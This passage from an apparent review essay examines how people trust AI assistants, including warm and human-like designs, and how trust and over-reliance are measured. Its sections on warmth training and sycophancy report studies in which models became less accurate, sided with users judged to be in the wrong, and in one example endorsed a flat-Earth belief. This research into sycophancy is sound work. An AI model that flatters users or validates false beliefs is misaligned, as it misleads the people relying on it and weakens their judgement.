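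The evidence for this is weak, however. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas used a statistical model to predict which students would choose AI in three situations where students preferred it, based on their background and their trust in the various guides. Given one student who chose AI and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher between 54% and 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers emphasise another measure, average precision, on which the model scored between 0.86 and 0.88. But in a situation where 74% of students choose AI, a random ranking would score about 0.74 on that measure.

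The students also had to choose an adviser. A student who does not trust priests, peers or adults has only the AI and the voice assistant left, and may pick the AI without trusting it much. To show that trust transfers, researchers would have to lower people's trust in a human adviser, for example by having the adviser give some participants bad advice. They could then see whether those participants trusted an AI more than the others did. They could also let participants decline advice altogether.

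People can prefer humans to machines even when they trust both equally. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite a study of football linesmen in which people's trust in robots and humans was statistically comparable, but they consistently favoured humans, for reasons that included tradition and familiarity. Similarly, someone who declines an AI travel agent may trust it as much as a human one but prefer to deal with a person.

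### When an adviser uses AI

Human advisers increasingly use AI themselves, so a person often doesn't choose between the two. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Draper and colleagues, 2026), 77 people played students who needed a course schedule. Each went through one of five scripted meetings with an academic adviser. In some, an AI checked the schedule automatically, and in others it checked when the adviser asked. The adviser sometimes made a mistake, but the AI always caught it, so every student left with a valid schedule.

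Participants then rated the advisor's expertise from 1 to 7 and said how likely they were to use the advisor again.

| What happened | Advisor's expertise | Would use again |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor worked alone, no mistake | 6.36 | 6.36 |
| Advisor asked AI to check, no mistake | 6.01 | 6.22 |
| AI checked automatically, no mistake | 6.01 | 6.00 |
| AI checked automatically and found a mistake | 5.58 | 5.27 |
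| Advisor asked AI to check, and it found a mistake | 4.99 | 4.69 |

Participants were less willing to return to an advisor who asked for a check that found a mistake than to one who worked alone without error or one whose requested check found nothing. They also rated the advisor whose check found a mistake as less expert than the one who worked alone, which was the only statistically reliable difference in expertise ratings. Ratings of benevolence and integrity did not differ reliably, so people seem to have taken the mistake as a sign of limited skill rather than bad character.

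Trust in the AI, and in the advisor and AI as a team, also showed no reliable change, even when the AI saved a student from an invalid schedule. But each group had only about 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The AI in the experiment never made an error, so this result isn't evidence that people forgive machines more readily than they forgive people. A direct comparison would need meetings in which the AI proposed a bad schedule and the advisor caught it. The researchers also included no condition in which an advisor made a mistake without any AI involved, because they wanted every student to end up with a correct schedule. We therefore can't tell how much of the drop came from the mistake alone.

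Kim and colleagues suggest that automatic checking may protect an advisor's reputation better than checking on request, because asking for help after an error draws attention to the advisor's uncertainty. Expertise ratings were 5.58 with automatic checking and 4.99 with checking on request, but the difference was too uncertain to establish this. If the difference is real, it shows a problem with calibration, because both advisors made the same kind of mistake and the one who asked for a check was rated lower despite arguably being more careful. A system designed to protect the advisor's reputation could teach students to trust the wrong advisors.

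This possibility would matter on the relational view because it concerns who starts the check and when. It would not show up in either the advisor's record or the AI's.

### Which causes might carry over

If the human-human view is right, the things that make people trust each other should also make them trust assistants. *How and why humans trust* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2023) is a meta-analysis of 338 studies of trust between people, published from 1974 to 2018. It groups many possible influences on trust by whether they belong to the person who trusts, the person being trusted, or the situation they share. In the experiments, the best predictors of how trustworthy someone seemed were that person's reputation and how close the two people were.

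Reputation should easily become a basis for trust in assistants, as it is for trust in people, because assistants have reviews and their users talk to each other. Lee and See describe a rumour that changed how people responded to false alarms, which shows that hearsay affects trust in machines too.

Closeness is much less likely to carry over intact from people to machines. Two friends are close partly because each has done things for the other and would be hurt by a betrayal. A user can feel close to an assistant that remembers her birthday, but the assistant has no friendship to lose. If she trusts it more because of that feeling, closeness is still causing trust, but without what makes it a reasonable basis for trust between friends.

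Some influences on trust may fade with use. Hancock and colleagues describe research in which co-workers of a similar race and ethnicity trusted each other more at first, but similarity mattered less after they had worked together longer. An assistant's voice or apparent background might likewise affect a user's trust during the first few jobs, then matter less as the user learns what the assistant can do. This is only a plausible guess, and testing it would require following users over time.

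Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas cite meta-analyses in which the characteristics of the person who trusts had only small effects on trust in AI. These characteristics might be expected to carry over best from trust in people to trust in machines, since a person brings the same personality to a travel agent and an AI assistant. The two researchers add that the known influences on trust predict it least well for chatbots. One reason may be that "a chatbot" can mean anything from a shop's help page to a general assistant, so a user's trust depends heavily on which one she has in mind.

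Even between people, the causes of trust are less certain than the number of studies suggests. Of the 2,185 effect sizes in Hancock and colleagues' analysis, 2,125 were correlations and only 60 came from experiments. A correlation between communication and trust, for example, could arise because talking builds trust or because people talk more to those they already trust. Making an assistant more talkative therefore might not make people trust it more.

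### Same words, same behaviour, same causes

The claim that people trust machines as they trust people can mean that they describe their trust in both in the same words, that they behave the same way towards both, or that they trust both for the same reasons. Evidence for one of these is often presented as if it supported the others.

People use the same words to describe trust in machines and trust in people. Kim and colleagues asked about trust in the advisor, the AI and the team with almost identical questions, and participants' answers were consistent enough to combine into a single score for each. But people may give a machine and a person the same score while expecting different things from them, just as someone can say she trusts both her bank and her brother.

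The evidence on whether people trust machines as they trust people is mixed. Operators' trust fell after poor performance by either a machine or a supposed colleague, and they delegated less when they trusted less. But they acted more strongly on a loss of trust in the machine. Students also rejected more good help from automated aids than from people, and forecasters gave up on an algorithm more readily than on a person. These results support the human-automation view's warning against relying too heavily on research about trust between people, though they come from studies of older, simpler machines.

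The claim about causes has the least support. Operators' beliefs about how others saw them influenced delegation to a colleague but not to a controller, which suggests that at least one cause differs. Lee and See also describe a 2002 brain-imaging study in which people played a game that rewarded cooperation. The orbital frontal cortex became active after successful cooperation with either a person or a computer, but the anteroventral striatum did so only with a person. Inferring particular feelings from brain activity is risky, but the result does not suggest that people experience the two kinds of cooperation in the same way.

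A modern version of the pasteurisation experiment could test the causes directly. Participants would plan a series of trips with real money and could delegate each booking to a partner. The partner would always be the same AI, making mistakes at the same points, but half the participants would believe it was a person. In each group, some participants would bear the full cost of a wrong booking and others only half, with the rest deducted from the supposed person's pay or refunded by the assistant's provider. The researchers would also ask participants how responsible they felt, since people who share a cost may not feel they share the blame.

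Suppose that, when participants bear the whole loss, a mistake cuts delegation by 40 percentage points with an AI and by 20 with a partner labelled as a person. If the two drops become equal once participants feel equally responsible, then responsibility explains the difference. If the 20-point gap remains, something else about the label causes it. To test whether participants care about their partner's opinion of them, the researchers could tell some that their partner will rate them after each trip. On the human-human view, a rating from an AI should affect participants much as a person's would. On the human-automation view, it should have little effect unless it has consequences.

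The researchers would have to check that participants believed the label, which is harder now that an AI can write like a person. They could test the relational view in the same experiment by letting some participants see each booking and change it before paying. If this control affected trust and delegation more than the label did, how people and machines share the work would matter more than whether people trust machines as they trust people.

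## Do warm, human-like assistants lead people to rely on them too much?

An assistant can talk like a friend even when its users know it is a machine. It might have a face and a voice, say it is sorry about a cancelled train, or tell a user that she has made a good choice. Researchers disagree about how these human-like cues affect trust. Some think they help, because people expect other people to make mistakes and so may judge a human-like assistant's errors more realistically. Others think they raise trust without making the assistant more trustworthy.

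### Advisers with faces

*Almost Human* (de Visser, Monfort and colleagues, 2016) offers evidence for a benefit. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human that gradually became less reliable. Trust in the more human-like advisers held up better as the advice got worse, and this effect was larger when there was more uncertainty. The avatar may have reminded people of a person, so they didn't expect the perfection that Madhavan and Wiegmann think people expect of machines. When the advisers also tried to repair trust as a person would, the differences between them largely disappeared, so what an adviser does after a mistake may matter more than how human it looks.

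A later replication, *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, casts doubt on the effect. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. After each guess, they saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust in it, and made a final choice. The recommendations were all correct at first, then 67.5% correct, then 50%, and finally all wrong. Trust fell differently depending on the adviser, but there was little evidence that it was resilient for any of them.

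Other studies of appearance also found small effects. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation, with advice from a robot. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference, and people trusted the most human-like virtual robot only modestly more than the least human-like one. In *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens*, a thesis that used videos of human-like agents, Webb found that people may base their trust more on how well an agent performs than on how human it seems.

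INSEAD Knowledge's *Could more human AI undermine trust* predicts the opposite of trust resilience. If people see an AI system as able to act on its own account, its failure may feel like a betrayal and hurt more than a fault in a tool. Each prediction could be right about different mistakes. A user might forgive a friendly assistant for misreading a timetable, but if she learns that it has been steering her to expensive hotels, she might be angrier with it than with a plain search page that did the same.

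### When should trust survive a mistake?

Trust that survives errors can be good or bad, depending on whether the errors are likely to recur. A user has no reason to give up on an assistant over a ten-minute fault on an airline's website, but should trust it less as soon as an update breaks how it handles dates. The assistant's face and friendly voice are the same in both cases, so they can't help the user tell which has happened.

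The table below uses the levels of accuracy from the word-guessing study, with invented figures for one person's trust on a 100-point scale.

| Adviser's accuracy | Trust in a plain computer | Trust in an avatar |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 90 |
| 67.5% | 50 | 75 |
| 50% | 30 | 60 |
| 0% | 10 | 35 |

Her trust differs from the advisers' accuracy by an average of 14 points for the computer and 16 for the avatar. But she trusts the computer too little while it is still right at least half the time, and she still has some trust in the avatar when it is always wrong. A researcher who measured how slowly trust fell without comparing it with accuracy at each stage would call the avatar a success.

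### Turning warmth up and down

Researchers can change the manner of a language-model assistant without giving it a face. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 people each complete 18 interactions with a chatbot. For 58 of them, hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal, in all nine combinations. For the other 57, the instructions varied cognitive empathy (understanding the user's point of view) and affective empathy (sharing the user's feelings) in the same way.

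Each person discussed one topic: biology, 19th-century American history, a healthy lifestyle or relationships. After every two interactions, they rated the chatbot from 1 to 7 on several measures, including how human it seemed and how much they trusted it.

| Quality raised from minimal to maximal | Change in trust | Change in how human it seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No reliable change |
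| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No reliable change | +0.49 |

Competence had by far the largest effect on trust, as the human-automation view would predict. Warmth had a smaller effect, nearly all of which came from raising it from minimal to medium. An assistant may therefore need only medium warmth to gain this extra trust.

The effect of warmth on trust showed no sign of depending on competence. An incompetent chatbot seems to have gained about as much trust from being friendly as a competent one did, which is a problem for calibration. Participants also rated the warmest version as 0.40 points more competent than the coldest, although the study varied warmth and competence separately.

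Kadambi and colleagues did not measure reliance on wrong answers. They asked a single question about trust, and participants didn't have to act on an answer or decide whether to check it. The chatbot's instructions defined competence to include confidence, and warmth to include trustworthiness and sincerity. Some of the trust may therefore have been a response to a confident tone, and we can't tell how much of it the chatbot's answers deserved. The participants were young, averaging about 21, and all knew they were talking to an AI.

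### Training a model to be warm

Developers can also make a model friendlier by training it further, which may change more than its tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this using 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They instructed a language model to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

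The warm models made more mistakes on questions with clear right answers. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise of 7.4 points is substantial, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, but it is smaller than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract.

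The gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 percentage points when users expressed sadness along with their question. When users stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. In one example, a user says she is feeling down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, but the warm one offers sympathy and tells her she is right.

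Any extra training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models made between 3 points more errors and 13 points fewer than the originals, which suggests that the warmth caused the loss of accuracy. Shorter replies explained little of the effect. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. A developer who ran only those tests could easily release a less accurate assistant without knowing it.

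It is less clear how far this applies to today's assistants. The five models date from 2024, and their training was simpler than a large company's may be. Instructing models to be warm, rather than training them to be, had weaker and less consistent effects. The study's definition of warmth also included validating language, so the training may partly have taught the models to agree with people. A model that learned to be kind without validating everything might not lose accuracy in the same way.

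### Agreement wins trust

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in all 11 language models they tested. On average, the models endorsed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. Readers of a Reddit forum had judged the writers of 2,000 posts to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases on average.

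They then studied the effects on people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. After eight turns, those whose model had agreed with them felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

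They also preferred the model that agreed with them. In this experiment and another that used written dilemmas, people whose model agreed with them rated it 6% to 8% higher for ability and reliability, and 6% to 9% higher for integrity. They were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the gap in trust came from people liking agreement and how much from their disliking criticism. Some people in the live conversations may also have been right about their conflicts. The written dilemmas avoid this problem because a crowd of readers had judged the person in each one to be in the wrong. Agreement had a larger effect in the dilemmas, making participants feel 43% to 62% more in the right.

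Cheng and colleagues also tested friendliness separately from agreement, in an experiment where some replies had a warm, human-like style and others a neutral, machine-like one. The style had no reliable effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. It did affect their trust in the model's integrity, but the effect depended on whether the model agreed with them. Making a sycophantic assistant sound more like a machine would therefore probably not protect its users' judgement.

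Low trust may not protect people much once they have read an AI's advice. When people were told that a reply came from an AI, they trusted it less than the same reply attributed to a person, but it influenced them just as much. *Do not fear your robot overlords*, a thesis on eyewitness memory, reports a similar result. People watched a video of a crime and then read a misleading statement, supposedly by a robot. The robot's appearance did not affect how much the statement misled them, even when the researchers drew their attention to how much they trusted it.

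Participants who saw the adviser as more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. Sycophancy could therefore be worse in an assistant that seems impartial. A user may discount praise from a friend because she knows he is being kind, but take the same praise from a machine as an independent judgment.

The same pattern seems to occur outside experiments. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes research by Sharma and colleagues on real conversations with the assistant Claude. In some of them, users' beliefs, values or actions became less in keeping with reality, yet the users rated those conversations favourably. We can't tell from the conversation records alone whether the assistant caused the change, but the ratings suggest that developers shouldn't treat a good rating as evidence of good advice.

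### Three routes to over-reliance

The simplest way for an assistant's manner to cause over-reliance is by raising trust. For example, a user who always reads a hotel's cancellation terms before letting her assistant book might stop after a month of pleasant conversations, even though the assistant has become no better at reading them. Kadambi and colleagues' results make the rise in trust plausible, but they don't show that it leads people to check less. The evidence that a human-like appearance has such an effect is even weaker.

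Training an assistant to be warm can also make it less accurate, so a user can over-rely on it more without trusting it more. Suppose a user accepts everything her assistant tells her, and 10 in every 100 answers are wrong. If an update makes the assistant warmer and raises its error rate by the average amount in Ibrahim and colleagues' study, she will accept about 17 wrong answers in every 100. Her trust hasn't changed, but it now exceeds the level justified by the assistant's accuracy by a wider margin. A survey that measured only her trust would not detect this.

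When an assistant agrees with a user, it causes over-reliance by removing a cue to check the answer. A user who thinks her passport is valid for a trip will probably look it up if the assistant disagrees, but she has little reason to if it agrees.

Suppose, with invented figures, that she holds 100 beliefs about travel, 80 right and 20 wrong, and checks only those the assistant disputes. A frank assistant agrees with 76 of the right beliefs and 2 of the wrong ones, while a flattering one agrees with 78 of the right and 12 of the wrong.

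| | Frank assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs it agrees with | 78 | 90 |
| Of those, how many are right | 76 (97%) | 78 (87%) |
| Mistakes she never checks | 2 | 12 |

She leaves six times as many mistakes unchecked with the flattering assistant as with the frank one. She also has fewer reasons to doubt the flattering assistant, because it disputes only 10 of her beliefs while the frank one disputes 22. If she judges an assistant by how often it confirms her beliefs, she will conclude that the flattering one is more accurate.

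Cheng and colleagues' experiments offer some support for the idea that agreement makes people check less. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider that person's point of view, so they gave users less reason to reconsider. Mitchell and colleagues cite an argument that an agreeable tone and a smooth conversation can remove the friction that people need for independent judgement. Neither source directly shows a drop in checking. To show that, researchers would have to let participants look up the answer and count how often they did.

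The routes can reinforce each other. If a user tells a warm assistant that she is upset about a trip and gets the trip's details wrong, the assistant is more likely to give her a wrong answer. That answer will probably agree with her, and its friendly tone may make her trust it more.

### Can an assistant be responsive without flattering its user?

A friendly manner that raises trust is mainly a problem for the human-human view, which needs an account of when cues such as kindness are good evidence about a machine. Training that lowers accuracy is a problem for all three views, and developers can detect it by testing the assistant. An assistant's agreement with its user is most troublesome for the relational view, because that view calls for responsive assistants, and a flattering assistant is responsive in one sense, since it picks up on what its user hopes to hear and provides it.

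Defenders of the view can reply that responsivity means giving responses that serve the user's goals. Someone who asks whether she treated her sister badly may hope to hear that she didn't, but her goal may be to stay on good terms with her sister. Empty reassurance is unresponsive by that standard. Chiou and Lee's framework also helps to explain what goes wrong over time. The user takes agreement as a sign that the assistant has considered her view and found it sound. If the assistant's strategy is to agree with nearly everything, its agreement becomes weak evidence of that, but she may keep trusting it as much as before.

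This reply is convincing only if someone can judge usefulness without relying on users' ratings. Users can rate the wrong assistant more highly, as in Yang's letter experiment. Cheng and colleagues' participants likewise rated the sycophantic responses about 9% to 15% higher in quality.

Some evidence suggests that an assistant can be responsive without flattering people. Cheng and colleagues wrote replies that were warm in style but still told people they were in the wrong. Kadambi and colleagues' participants trusted a chatbot more and found it more useful when it seemed to understand the user's point of view, but not when it seemed to share the user's feelings. An assistant may therefore be able to give people much of what they value by working out what they mean, without echoing their feelings.

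It isn't yet known whether developers can reliably train an assistant to do this. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They haven't shown that either approach would work. Developers may also have little commercial reason to try, since people say they are more likely to return to a model that agrees with them.

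Suppose the user in the Edinburgh example has had a bad week and writes that she is sure her father can just turn up and use the wheelchair space on the train, but the assistant knows that this train's spaces are taken. A successful reply might be responsive without flattering her by saying not to worry. It could acknowledge that she has had a lot to arrange, tell her plainly that the spaces are taken, and offer her the next train with a free space.

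A developer could test for the difference by changing one thing at a time. If only the user's mood changes, the assistant's tone may change, but its answer about the wheelchair space should stay the same. If the facts change while her mood and belief stay the same, the answer should change too. Ibrahim and colleagues already run the first test by adding sadness to a question without changing its correct answer.

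## How can trust and over-reliance be measured?

Researchers can measure how much a user trusts an assistant by asking her, observing how she uses it, or recording her body's reactions while she uses it. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn and colleagues (2021) sort existing measures into these three kinds and match them to the parts of Mayer and colleagues' model. Trust is one of the model's six parts, and researchers can't observe it directly. Questionnaires often measure how trustworthy a system seems, which comes before trust, while behavioural measures record what comes after it. None of these measures shows whether the trust is warranted, so researchers also need evidence about the assistant.

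### Questionnaires

The most widely used trust questionnaire is by Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 to 7. Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The others include "The system is reliable", "The system has integrity" and "I am familiar with the system". Familiarity does not necessarily indicate trust, since a user may be familiar with an assistant that often gets her bookings wrong.

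The questionnaire became popular with little evidence that it worked. Expert reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of questionnaires about robots and automation, note that Jian and colleagues didn't define trust and reported no test of reliability or validity. The development work used single words, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether anyone had tested the final statements.

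*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes two studies in which 540 Americans read about AI applications, such as a virtual assistant, and filled in a trust questionnaire. Trust scores were much higher when the application performed well than when it performed badly, and when it acted with integrity than when it didn't. The questionnaire can therefore detect a lack of integrity, at least when a written description makes it obvious, but a user whose assistant hides its commissions has no such description.

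Averaging trust and distrust into a single score can also mislead. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures*, had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy chatbots and automated vehicles. The ratings fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than the single scale that Jian and colleagues proposed. Suppose a user gives 6 on the 7-point scale to all seven trust statements because her assistant is nearly always right, and 6 to all five distrust statements because she suspects its motives. Researchers reverse the distrust ratings before averaging, so those 6s become 2s and her score is 4.3, close to the 4.0 of someone with no opinion who answers 4 throughout. The split may partly reflect wording, since people tend to answer negative statements alike, but Scharowski and colleagues make a good case for reporting the two scores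 separately.

Other questionnaires separate the bases of trust. Choung and colleagues' Trust in AI Scale (2023) has 11 items on competence, benevolence and integrity, and combines the last two as "human-like trust". *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) tested whether people distinguish benevolence from integrity on this scale, and kept the two combined because their scores correlated at .966. Either people don't distinguish an AI's benevolence from its integrity, or the items don't capture the difference. In both cases, it would be hard to use the scale to identify an assistant that is open about its rules but puts its provider's interests before the user's.

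*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) presents a scale that adds affective (emotional) trust and perceived risk. People with higher scores tended to use AI more often (r = .44) and reported stronger tendencies towards addiction to it (r = .38), so a high score could reflect either good experience with AI or problematic use.

Few of these items concern the company behind the system. But Körber's 19-item questionnaire, as listed in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025), includes statements that the developers are trustworthy and take the user's well-being seriously. These statements come closer to the distinction Manzini and colleagues draw between trusting an assistant and trusting its developer.

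The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) has nine items, four on how well a person understands the system and five on how well it performs, but none on motives. That is suitable for a pump, but the user whose assistant books the £145 hotel could honestly rate it highly on both, because she knows that it books hotels and has never seen it make a mistake. TOAST also can't show whether she is wrong to believe she understands it.

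The 30-item scale in *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* (Wischnewski, Doebler and Krämer, 2025) is broader, measuring ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. Despite its name, it is not the scale by Choung and colleagues. Wischnewski et al. found that scores on older scales are related mostly to global trust and less closely to the specific factors, especially vigilance.

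A total TAIS score still mostly reflects a general impression. Wischnewski, Beisemann and colleagues (2024) tested a 30-item version and put the reliability of the total score at .97 to .98, with general trust accounting for .75 to .80. About four fifths of the consistent differences between people's totals came from general trust. A researcher who wants to know whether users think an assistant is biased has to look at the items about bias separately, and even those answers don't show whether it is biased. Thirty items are also too many to answer after every booking.

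### Behaviour and physiological signals

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by watching what people do. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) summarises Kohn and colleagues' list of trusting behaviours, which includes agreeing with a system, delegating work to it, intervening, checking its output and staking something on it. But as Lee and See warned, workload and lack of time also affect all of these behaviours.

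A person's score on a trust questionnaire may not match how much they rely on a system. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022), 294 people sorted pictures of full bullet cartridges from those of empty casings. They could use a program called Helper, which was right either 90% or 60% of the time. In the last part of the experiment, they decided whether to use Helper for four pictures at a time, and the penalty for a mistake varied. The share of people who sorted by hand closely followed the size of the penalty, but scores on the TOAST trust questionnaire at the end did not correlate with how much people relied on Helper.

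*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* seems to suggest the opposite. Scores on Jian and colleagues' trust scale strongly predicted whether people intended to use an application, and statistical models that included these scores explained over 70% of the variation in those intentions. But participants rated their trust and their intentions one after the other, about a system they had only read about. Porter and Fealing's participants had to make real choices, although they could earn at most a dollar in bonuses, which may have been too little to make them feel vulnerable.

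Physiological signals, such as heart rate, sweating and brain activity, don't depend on what people are willing or able to say about themselves. Kohn and colleagues consider them a possible way to measure trust itself, but one with weaknesses of its own. When an assistant prepares to buy a £400 ticket, the user's heart may beat faster because she distrusts the assistant, because £400 is a lot of money, or because she is looking forward to the trip. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare the same purchase with and without the assistant. The signals may be most useful for showing when something changed, so that researchers can ask the user about that moment. More practically, eye-tracking can show whether she looked at the cancellation terms before approving the purchase.

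### Two users of the same assistant

Behaviour is a better guide when researchers know which answers were right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts 76 of the right answers and 14 of the wrong ones. User B accepts 80 answers at random, on average 64 right and 16 wrong. Both users give the opposite answer whenever they reject the assistant's.

| | User A | User B |
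|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 90 | 80 |
| Over-reliance: wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Under-reliance: right answers rejected | 4 of 80 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Final answers right | 82 | 68 |

B makes more mistakes of both kinds than A, and he would do better by accepting everything, which would give him 80 right answers. But his acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy, so a researcher who compared only those two numbers would call him perfectly calibrated and say that A relies on the assistant too much.

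Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a faint signal from background noise, expresses the difference in one number. Here the signal is a right answer. The hit rate is the share of right answers a user accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers she accepts. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes 1.64. For A, *d′* is *z*(0.95) − *z*(0.70) = 1.64 − 0.52, or about 1.1. For B, both rates are 80%, so *d′* is 0. B has the right average level of reliance but no resolution, in Lee and See's sense.

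Sensitivity is separate from a person's general willingness to accept answers. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, someone with A's sensitivity does best, under the theory's usual assumptions, by accepting about 92 of the 100 answers, so A is right to accept more answers than are correct.

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs £40 in wasted bookings, while rejecting a right one costs £10 in time. A's mistakes then cost her £600. With the same sensitivity but more caution, she could accept about 57 right and 6 wrong answers, and her mistakes would cost about £470. The acceptance rate that reflects good calibration therefore depends on what each kind of mistake costs and how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones.

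### Agreement and reliance

A user can agree with an assistant without relying on it. Suppose a user answered each of 100 questions before seeing the assistant's answer, and got 70 right. Her answer matched the assistant's on 62 questions, and 56 of those shared answers were right. On the other 38, the assistant was right 24 times and she was right 14 times. She then switched to the assistant's answer on 28 of the 38, which was right in 20 cases and wrong in 8.

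Her 90% acceptance rate therefore includes 62 questions that she would have answered the same way without the assistant. On the other 38, where its answer differed from hers, she followed it 28 times, or 74%. Similarly, 6 of the 14 wrong answers she accepted were ones she had already given herself. The assistant did not introduce those mistakes, though it may have removed a reason to check them.

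Recording people's answers before and after advice changes what they do. Someone who has already committed to an answer may think harder about the advice, or defend the answer out of pride. Such experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance among users who ask their assistant first and never form their own opinion. The method also suits advice better than actions taken on a user's behalf, since few people plan a whole trip themselves before asking an assistant to book one.

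### Two sources of lost performance

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to counting every accepted error as over-reliance, since even someone who is right to follow a very accurate AI will accept its mistakes. The usual definition also leads to contradictions. In many experiments, a person working with an AI does worse than the AI alone, which suggests people rely on it too little. But when researchers count the errors, they mostly find people accepting wrong advice, which suggests they rely on it too much.

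Guo and colleagues instead imagine a decision-maker who chooses between two recommendations, the AI's and the person's own. They define her reliance level, *γ*, only for cases where the two differ:

*γ = Pr(final choice = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)*

For User A, this is the 74% above. To judge whether 74% is too high, they compare her with a rational decision-maker who sees the question and both answers, and knows how likely each is to be right. Suppose that 28 of A's 38 disagreements with the assistant concern cities she has never visited, where the assistant is right 22 times, and that 10 concern her home city, where it is right only twice. A rational decision-maker would follow the assistant on the 28 and trust her own answers on the 10. With one point for each right answer, the scores are:

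| Score | What it means | User A |
|---|---|---|
| *R₀*, the baseline | The better of always following the AI and always following oneself | 80 |
| *R*, the benchmark | The rational decision-maker's score | 86 |
| *Rᵐ*, the benchmark at the user's own reliance level | The rational decision-maker's score if she must follow the AI as often as the user does | 86 |
| *B*, the actual score | What the user achieved | 82 |

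The framework then divides the shortfall in two:

*Δ = R − R₀*

*reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ*

*discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ*

Here *Δ*, the most that good use of both sources could add, is 6 points. A's reliance loss is 0, because she follows the assistant exactly as often as the rational decision-maker would. Her discrimination loss is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, because she follows it on the wrong questions. Someone who always followed the assistant would score 80, with a reliance loss of 100% and no discrimination loss. It would help A to know that the assistant does poorly on questions about her home city, but not to be told to trust it less overall.

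Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions. The experiment was therefore unlikely to show people and AI together doing better than the AI alone.

Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers suspected that explanations did not improve results because they made people rely on the AI too much. A reanalysis found that people did over-rely on the AI, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept.

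In the third, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have helped them rely on the AI about as much as they should, but not to recognize when it was right.

These results depend on how well the researchers could estimate the benchmark. When every case is different, as with hotel reviews, they can't observe how often the AI is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues' main estimate then treats the outcomes as if they had been predictable, which gives the rational decision-maker the benefit of hindsight and can exaggerate discrimination loss. They confirmed their conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

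The framework also assumes that the person has her own opinion, consults the AI before deciding, and picks one of the two answers. Someone estimating the cost of a holiday might instead take a figure halfway between hers and the assistant's, which the formulas don't allow. Discrimination loss can also have two causes, since the person may misjudge how often the assistant is right or how often she is right herself.

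### Putting a number on calibration

Guo and colleagues' formulas measure behaviour, so they don't show whether a person's trust, as an attitude, matches an assistant's trustworthiness. Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure that. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), a 2023 survey by Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller found that methods vary so much that results are often hard to compare. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) sets aside trust calibration as "heterogeneously defined and measured" and instead examines how accurately people judge trustworthiness.

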